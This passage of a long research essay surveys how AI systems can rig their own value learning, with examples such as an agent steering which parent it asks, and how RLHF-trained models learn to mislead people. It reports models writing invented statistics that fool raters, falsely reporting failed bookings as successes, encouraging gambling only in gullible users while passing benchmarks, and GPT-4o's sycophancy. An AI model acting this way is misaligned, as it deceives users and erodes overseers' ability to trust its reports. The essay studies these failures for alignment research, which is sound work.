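*Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay that introduced the 2020 paper, explains the difference with a coin on a rock. Someone who walks over to look will become certain of heads or tails but can't predict which, so their expected belief in heads stays at 50%. Someone who is allowed to turn the coin over can make sure they see heads. If a system's goal depends on what the coin shows at the end, both visits look like "checking the coin", but only the first is learning.

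The essay also shows that a careful procedure can be riggable while a careless one is not. Suppose a system must learn which of two goals people prefer, and can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. If it immediately asks a guard at random and obeys the answer, its process counts as proper learning, although it will obey the liar half the time. If it first works out which guard is truthful, and commits to that guard's answer only once it is certain, it can rig the result. When it expects an unwelcome answer, it can stop just short of certainty, or use the time to force the guard to say something else.

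### What a riggable system will give up

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the goal depends only on the environment, and a system that updates its beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule cannot expect those beliefs to move in any particular direction.

The converse holds only in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, but the second can involve learning very artificial facts. For the child with independent parents, the construction sets the goal to 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and the reverse if both would say "doctor". If they would disagree,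 the goal is the average of the two rewards. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers the father equally likely to agree or disagree, and the goals in those two cases average to exactly the banker reward, although neither goal is what a parent would mean by "banker".

The paper's other main result is about policies that *sacrifice reward with certainty*, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function that the process could select. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under both career goals. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because it will then be judged as a banker and score 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father would have scored a point higher under either goal: 10 instead of 9 by the standards of a banker, and 1 instead of 0 by the standards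 of a doctor.

If a process is unriggable, the policy with the highest value never makes this kind of sacrifice. If it is riggable, the best policy does so under some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces the goals the process can select with other goals, in a way that preserves averages, and leaves unchanged how the process responds to evidence. Not every riggable system wastes reward. In the example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother if there is no penalty for asking. But nothing in the structure of a riggable process prevents waste, so whether it happens depends on which goals the process is choosing between.

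### Two parents in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested this behaviour with a simulated system in a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north of the starting point and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The system asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer fixes its goal. If it asks neither parent, its goal remains an even mixture of the two rewards.

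The researchers trained the system 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to. They compared it with a "counterfactual" system, whose goal was always whatever the mother would have said. The table shows the ordinary system's results measured both by its own final goal and by the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as correct.

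| What the parents would say | What the ordinary system does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
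| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the system has learned from earlier rounds that the mother always says "banker", yet it takes five steps to hear her say so instead of one step to the money. Its learning process changes the goal only when her answer is part of the history, so knowing what she would say isn't enough. Asking her is a pointless question because the system already knows the answer. It is also a sacrifice with certainty, because going straight north would have saved 0.4 points under either goal.

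In the second setting, the system chooses not to ask. If it heard "doctor", it could score at most 0.7 after the detour to the father. Without asking, its goal stays half banking, and bringing back the money scores 4.9 under that goal (half of 10, less 0.1 for the step). Its true score is −0.1, because the parents wanted a doctor and it brought back money.

The third setting is unriggable, and the system asks the father only because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree, which happens half the time, and scores −0.3 when they disagree, because it then follows the wrong instruction. Its true average is therefore 2.45. The counterfactual system spends two more steps reaching the mother and averages 5.0. In the last setting the parents always agree, so it doesn't matter whom the system asks.

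These results illustrate the theory but don't test it independently, because the researchers wrote the rules that made each odd policy the best one, and Q-learning then found it. The grid shows only that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit a riggable process in a world with 36 possible states.

### Reversing a goal without shifting the average

Asking the nearer parent is a fairly mild failure. Armstrong and colleagues describe a worse one that can occur with an unriggable process. A system is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and its goal will be for that side to win. Before the toss, the system can flip a switch that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that its goal would be for its opponent to win.

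Each goal still has a probability of one half after the switch is flipped, so the process is unriggable. But the system should flip the switch, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. If it wins half its games against an equal opponent and can lose 95% of them when it tries, the switch raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.95.

The average doesn't show the change because it treats the goals separately from the circumstances in which they apply. A dinner app could have the same problem if it planned elaborate meals for guests and simple ones for weeknights, and could swap the two labels in its own records. Someone checking for a drift towards easy answers would see a normal overall share of "elaborate" and "simple" requests, and would notice the swap only by comparing each request with the evening it was for.

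### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell a system to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, the system can only discover what is inside. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own note. The remedy is to tell it to maximise what someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own note in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what that person would have written.

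To apply this in general, the designers choose a default policy, π₀. For each environment, they take the histories that the default policy would have produced and what the learning process would have concluded from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

These probabilities depend only on the environment, as the definition of uninfluenceable requires. The system can then act differently from the default policy. It uses what it observes to estimate which environment it is in, and therefore what it would have learned by following the default policy.

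The counterfactual system in the grid used a default policy of walking east until it reached the mother. Its goal was whatever she would have told it, so it did not make the pointless trip, refuse to ask or favor the nearer parent. In the chess example, a default of leaving the switch alone would make flipping it useless, because the system's goal would be the same either way. A dinner app could take as its goal the answer the cook would have given to a plainly worded question on a Sunday morning. An answer from a hectic Tuesday would then matter only if it helped to predict the Sunday one.

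The designers have to define in advance what counts as asking, what counts as an answer and who can give one. In the grid, "asking" means entering a square, and there is no doubt about who the parents are. A household app would need definitions that cover a shrug, a message typed by the cook's daughter and a reply to a question the app had only implied. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem, which is how a program's symbols come to refer to things in the world, and they leave it unsolved.

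The remedy prevents a system from choosing its own teacher, but somebody still has to choose that teacher by picking a good default policy. If the researchers had chosen to walk west, the father's answer would have become the right one by definition, and nothing in the mathematics would have ruled that out. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, another essay on the problem, also questions whether it is clear how to define the preferences people would have had. It suggests examining the outcome instead, because if a learning process is honest, the values people end up with should not depend sensitively on the values the system started with. A developer could test this by giving one copy of the dinner app a head start at planning curries and another a head start at roasts. If the first app's users came to favour curry and the second's came to favour roasts, the apps would probably be steering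 them.

Preventing this steering can also conflict with correcting the system. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the system's behaviour can affect how they modify it. Developers who want to fix mistakes as they find them may therefore have to accept some opportunity for steering, and the researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable".

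A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that making a learning process uninfluenceable does not prevent the behaviour people worry about. Suppose a system has a fixed goal of making its teacher smile. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because the goal can never change, but the system has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection is correct, because uninfluenceability protects the process that selects the goal, and a goal that concerns people's reactions can still reward manipulating them. The commenter thought a useful definition would need to represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

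### Why a Bayesian learner should not gain by steering

Critics of the steering argument say that the systems in these examples have an obvious design flaw. A natural design assumes that people's preferences cause their answers. The system starts with probabilities for the possible preferences and updates them by Bayes' rule. If it can predict that a loaded question will produce the answer "curry", that answer is no evidence that the cook wants curry, and its probabilities don't change. If it can't predict this, it has no reason to choose the loaded question. Either way, it doesn't expect to gain by steering.

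The argument rests on a short identity. For any question q,

Σ P(a | q) P(R | a, q) = P(R)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. Averaged over the answers it might hear, the system's later belief in each reward function equals its present belief. If it could foresee a shift, it would have made the shift already. Such a system would not refuse to ask, either, because a free question never lowers the expected value of its next decision.

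Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the system uses the answer. Suppose the dinner app thinks the cook is equally likely to want curry or roasts. A week of curries is worth 9 points if she wants curry, and a week of the wrong dish is worth nothing. A week of roasts is worth only 5 points if she wants roasts, because roasts take longer and she often ends up not making them. On a quiet Sunday she answers correctly 90% of the time. On a busy evening she says "curry" 90% of the time, whatever she wants. The table gives the score that each of four versions of the app would expect from asking her at each time.

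| How the app treats her answer | Expects from asking on Sunday | Expects from asking on a busy evening |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, knowing how busy evenings affect her | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| As evidence, unaware that busy evenings affect her | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| As the definition of its goal | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| As 90% reliable evidence when updating, though its planner knows how busy evenings affect her | 6.3 | 7.7 |

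The critics are right about the first two versions. The app that accounts for busy evenings has no expected gain from asking on one, since it would score 4.5 anyway by planning curry without asking. It therefore waits for Sunday. The unaware app has no incentive to prefer either time. It might ask on a busy evening by chance and get a misleading answer, but that would be the kind of error described in the previous section.

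The third version prefers the busy evening. Its goal is to provide whatever the cook says, so it does better if she says "curry", which she is more likely to do on a busy evening. Critics respond that nobody needs to build a system this way, because it is more natural to model preferences as coming before answers. Defenders of the argument reply that many practical methods do maximise approval, and that nobody has a reliable model connecting what people say to what they want. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example is like this third version, because a parent's answer determines which career is right.

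One part of the fourth version predicts the cook's answers correctly, while another ignores those predictions and takes the answers at face value. As a result, before asking on a busy evening, the system expects its probability that curry is right to rise from 50% to an average of 82%, which no consistent Bayesian could expect. Asking then would actually deliver about 4.3 points, not 7.7.

Mixtures like this are easy to build by accident, because engineers often train the reward model and the policy separately. The usual response model has no term for the wording or timing of a query, so the reward model cannot discount the answer to a loaded question. The policy learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to high scores, and it could learn how wording affects its scores without representing anything about the cook's preferences. As with any online training, the policy has an incentive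 to ask loaded questions only if its objective also counts rewards that it collects after the reward model has changed.

Another weakness of the reply is that a perfectly consistent Bayesian can start from a bad model of people. A system that assumes people always report their feelings accurately would believe someone who says, at gunpoint, that they have never been happier. It could conclude that being held at gunpoint makes people happy, and then do it to more people. By its own model it would not be manipulating anyone, because it would never expect its beliefs to move in a chosen direction, but to an outside observer the result would look much like manipulation.

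### Questions that change what people want

The Bayesian reply assumes that a person's answer reflects a preference they already had, but some questions change the preference. Armstrong (2017), in *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window*, describes a person in a room with a closed window who values keeping it closed at 2 and opening it at 1. An AI system can suggest either. It can also suggest that the person watch a video about mountain climbing, which will make them long for fresh air and value the open window at 4, or look up the local pollution figures, which will frighten them irrationally and make them value the closed window at 3.

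| What the system suggests | What the person then does with the window | Value to the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open the window | Opens it, if they follow the suggestion | 1 |
| Keep the window shut | Keeps it shut | 2 |
| Watch the mountain video | Opens it | 4 |
| Look up the pollution | Keeps it shut | 3 |

A system that maximises the person's reward suggests the video. To do this, it needs only a reasonable estimate of how each suggestion will affect the person. It has also made no mistake about the evidence. After the video, the person really values the open window at 4, says so, and endorses what happened. Had the system suggested the pollution figures, the person would have endorsed the opposite outcome just as sincerely. So asking people afterwards whether they are satisfied can't reveal the problem.

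One objection is that the system should look for the person's true value for an open window and ignore the value the video produced. A bigger one is that suggesting the video is plainly manipulative, and that a system trying to learn someone's values should not interfere with them. Armstrong answered that both objections assume something the system has to learn. A person sees a room after a video about mountains as the same room. For the system, the two situations differ in countless small ways, and nothing in its data marks "open window" as the feature that should have the same value in both. If its theory of human error is that people never make mistakes, it has four situations with four values, and "manipulation" has no meaning in that theory.

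A better theory of human error would treat the video's effect as a distortion. But the theory that people secretly prefer the window open and keep failing to show it can also fit their behaviour, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Armstrong thinks people would reject this theory by appealing to their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how their preferences should form, such as not wanting a video to decide what they like. He doubts that a system would infer the right meta-preferences just by watching people make everyday choices. He wants designers to give people's stated meta-preferences explicit weight, though he concedes that his approach is "not really being defined at all".

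A designer could tell the system to satisfy the preferences people had before it spoke to them. In the window example, this works: the system would value the open window at 1 even after the video, and would suggest keeping the window shut. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this rule and several alternatives. In their model, a person has a changing cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state comes with its own reward function. The system's objective has to specify whose judgement counts at each step t:

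Real-time reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) as judged in the person's state at that moment, θₜ

Initial reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) as judged in the person's starting state, θ₀

Here sₜ is the situation and aₜ the system's action. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob initially rates being shown this material at −100, but once it has changed him he rates it at +100. Under real-time reward, a recommender that shows it ten times collects −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to keep showing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at the time.

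Judging by the initial state protects Bob if he starts out with no taste for conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system show him conspiracies forever, even after he might have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, although he might have come to question them later. Staged training can also cause lock-in. The policy can't steer answers that people have already given, but those people may change while the system is still serving them.

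Initial reward can also create an incentive to influence people. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, and if he did he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition should motivate him to become a poet, and he will then regret it.

Shortening the system's horizon, so that it ignores the long-term effects of what it says, reduces some of these incentives, but Carroll and colleagues found that it can introduce others. Each of the eight objectives they compared either permitted influence that people would probably object to or was so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings. They did not consider the problem hopeless, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do so.

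A mathematical description may not contain enough information to identify manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone could keep all the numbers in Bob's example and change the story so that the influence seemed welcome. For instance, a cook who is sure she hates fermented food might rate a dinner app's first suggestion of kimchi at −100, grow to love it, and rate every later one at +100. The best policy under real-time reward is the same as for Bob, but many people would be glad the app had persisted.

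People usually distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by its method, so they accept conversation and condemn brainwashing. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens to this distinction if a pleasant ten-minute conversation can do what brainwashing does. No human can currently overwhelm most other people that quickly, so people have rarely had to apply the rule that talking is harmless to a speaker who can predict exactly what each sentence will do.

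## Whether trained models learn to sway the people who rate them

When people rate a language model's replies, the reply is the query. The dinner app chooses between dishes that already exist, but a language model writes everything the rater reads, including the tone, the supporting evidence and whatever it says about its own mistakes. A model can earn a better rating by improving its answer or by making the same answer look better. Raters overlook more errors in confident answers even when nobody has trained a model to exploit this.

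An experiment can separate real from apparent improvement by measuring, before and after training, how often people approve a model's answers and how often those answers are right. If approval rises much more than correctness, training has made the model more convincing without making it much more accurate.

In ordinary RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model and has no direct contact with the raters. It may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model with outputs that would fool nobody. For example, one summarisation model maximised an automatic score by writing summaries that people could barely read. To sway people, a policy has to learn ways of raising the reward model's score that also raise real raters' scores.

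### Approving wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using paid evaluators and two tasks. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

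For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programming questions, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) about as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

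They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Readers could see the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
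|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column counts only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in how many problems the model solved can't explain the increase. Carelessness probably can't explain it either, since students made more mistakes on the programs written after RLHF despite spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

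The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards they were more consistent and included invented statistics that readers believed. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the program written before RLHF.

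Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and disputed whether this was ordinary RLHF. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training software cut them off after a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward almost nothing except a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

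They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had hardly changed in the original study. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or on its answering without reasoning. They did not rerun the human evaluation, and they tested only the general reward model.

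Wen's team defended withholding the story from the reward model in a reply printed in the critics' paper, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. The choice was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The team also noted that popular training libraries often truncate text and that smaller companies may lack the computing power for long inputs.

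This reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy, because real raters often can't check a claim, but developers would normally let a model read the document it has to answer questions about. The critique does not change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers. However, the story experiment tested training that could not reward the truth, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers.

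The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from ten students, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

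*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating of 5, and the model used more of four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). Ratings and misleading language rose together, but that alone does not show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

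### Training on users' reactions

Paid annotators usually rate replies from conversations they took no part in, so the model has no information about who will rate it. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so training on their thumbs up and thumbs down can teach a model to treat different people differently. This is useful when the model adapts to their needs, but dangerous when it adapts to their weaknesses.

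Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the updated model. They designed four kinds of conversation in which users would sometimes reward bad behaviour.

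| Conversation | What tended to please the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit, in one case by endorsing the sale of medicine taken from the user's pharmacy |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing that the booking had worked, since the user could not see that the tool had failed | Report a false success, or talk the user out of booking |
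| Advice about a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations at the start. The same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

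At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by splitting the users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and notes about these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other rewarded sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

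A small example shows why this strategy raises ratings. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 5, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and sound advice an 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that encourages everyone averages 2.14, one that encourages nobody averages 7.94, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 8.02. The targeted strategy scores best, but it beats the honest one by only 0.08 points, so a developer watching average satisfaction would barely notice the difference.

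The model could tell the groups apart without the word "gullible". In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to infer from the conversation which group the user belonged to. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and mistakenly did so with 20% of the others.

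Published benchmarks for toxic language and *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) largely failed to detect the change. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored about the same as before training. These benchmarks contain few of the cues that set off the harmful replies, so a model can pass them while treating a small group of users badly.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mixture. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

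The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to discourage users from booking. The filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it often missed this subtler tactic.

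The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before answering, and in that reasoning it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and cautioned that written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer. The experiment therefore shows targeted behaviour, but not whether the model planned to manipulate anyone.

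Simulated users cannot show how often real people would reward such replies. The researchers chose which reactions the users would have, and in three of the four settings the rater was the same kind of model as the one in training, so some of what the trained model learned may have been specific to that kind of rater. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky choices to reliably lead to better ratings. Real users would later find out that they have no ticket, and may complain or leave. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, if such a group exists.

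The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two turns did. They expect longer conversations to cause more harm with better training methods, but they did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provides evidence from real users. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

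The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. It published no test that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

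Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Like the training, the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on these measures, so the test was likely to favor the behavior it needed to catch.

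Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the favourable results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company later said that launching was the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

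OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may tire of flattery over time, so this change could help. But it also gives a model more opportunity to change what users want, which Carroll and colleagues identified as a source of incentives to influence people.

The episode shows that a reward built partly on users' approval can accompany a marked shift towards pleasing them, and that approval from other users can fail to reveal that shift. In its accounts, OpenAI does not say whether the model misled users about facts or singled out those who were easiest to please. The accounts are also the company's own and include no figures for how much the model's behaviour changed.

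### Where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with people's preferences, because raters often like replies that agree with them. If that were the whole explanation, a sycophantic model would be good evidence that training on ratings had taught it to win approval. Two 2026 studies tested this explanation on open models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training.

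Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) through training. Each model began as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate example answers, followed by preference training with DPO or a similar method. The researchers measured whether the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, echoed users' opinions, or flattered people who asked for personal advice.

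After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3, one on each test, while SmolLM3's scores never rose. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the data and the recipe. After a further training stage that rewarded answers a program could check, OLMo 3's final release was 12 points more likely to echo users' opinions than the model had been after preference training.

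Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that differed between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, and confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour. They measured how strongly each training dataset activated the pattern. In two of the three model families, preference data and supervised data activated it about equally on average, but there was far more supervised data. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most were supervised. The researchers call this suggestive evidence about causes, since they did not retrain any model without those datasets.

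Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two behaviours that other studies often combine. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded how much the claim changed the probability of each option. They measured how firmly a model held its answer by the *gap*, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for that answer to its probability for the option the user named.

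Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and option B a probability of 0.2, a gap of 1.25 in log probability. A second model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, a gap of 2.89. If the user's claim reduces each gap by 2, the first model switches to B and the second doesn't. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, although the claim influenced both equally.

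Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the question. Like the later versions, the base models gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. Giving in during a conversation mostly arose with further training. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

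Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up correct answers under pressure 59 to 78% of the time, far more than Yao and colleagues' results would suggest. The tests differed in ways that probably matter. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and had a language model grade the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer directly from the model's probabilities.

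Both studies show that a model can be sycophantic before anyone has trained it on ratings, so sycophancy by itself is not evidence that a model has learned to sway raters. An increase in sycophancy during training on ratings is better evidence. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found is better still, because the model directed harmful replies at the users whose ratings rewarded them. Neither study tested training on live users' reactions, as in the GPT-4o update, so their results don't rule out a larger effect from such training.

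### Whether models learn to ask convenient questions

In all of these experiments, people or simulated users judged replies, and none shows a model learning to choose or word its questions so that the answers suit it. A model could learn to agree with a person's existing opinion without learning to ask leading questions that produce an opinion, or the reverse.

The booking assistant came closest. After a failed booking, it sometimes asked questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?". A user who gave up the trip had less reason to be angry about the failure, so the model gained by casting doubt on the plan. In other conversations, it ignored the failure and asked the user for more information. Composer's clarifying questions postponed risky edits in a similar way. However, the booking model was avoiding a bad rating for a failure, whereas a dinner app that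 steered the cook towards curry would be asking about preferences and then acting on a distorted answer.

Work on training models to ask better questions mostly measures how much information the models obtain. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes models that practised on simulated users, some patient and some impatient, whose requests left out details. When the number of questions was fixed, training on patient users improved the effectiveness of the questions by 50.6 points, and training on impatient users by 48.7. When the models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and missed information they could have recovered, whereas Composer had asked too many.

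The choice of reward could decide whether this kind of training encourages steering. In *RPS* (2026), a model chooses prompts to draw out information that a user has not volunteered, and earns reward as its estimate of that information improves. If the reward compares the estimate with the truth, the model gains nothing from a convenient but false answer. But this training needs users whose hidden information the designers already know, which usually means simulated users.

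A single rating at the end of a conversation gives no such protection. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) notes that such a score does not show which questions were informative and which were wasted. It also does not show whether a question revealed what the user wanted or persuaded the user to want something easier to provide. Either kind of question can leave the user satisfied, so training could reinforce both.

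The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that models do not learn to sway raters through their questions, since a study that measures only how much a model finds out could miss it. A direct test could use simulated cooks with known tastes and two copies of the same dinner app, both free to word their own questions. The experimenters would reward one copy for matching the cooks' tastes and the other for the share of planned dinners that the cooks made. The second copy would be steering the cooks through its choice and wording of questions if it learned to ask more leading questions, or to ask on busy evenings, and more cooks who preferred roasts told it "curry". The simulated cooks would have to respond to leading questions as people do, so the experimenters would first need to measure how real users respond to them.

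## Separating the question from the action

Suppose the dinner app plays cheerful music whenever it asks the cook to rate a meal, and she rates every dish higher while the music plays. Ordinary training would reinforce playing the music because it raises the ratings, even though it doesn't improve the dinner. Several proposals try to prevent an action from affecting the feedback used to evaluate it. The evidence for them consists of arguments, proofs, tests in small simulated worlds, and two experiments with a language model.

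### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, described an early version of the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A system called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after several hours of thought, or with help from assistants and powerful computers.

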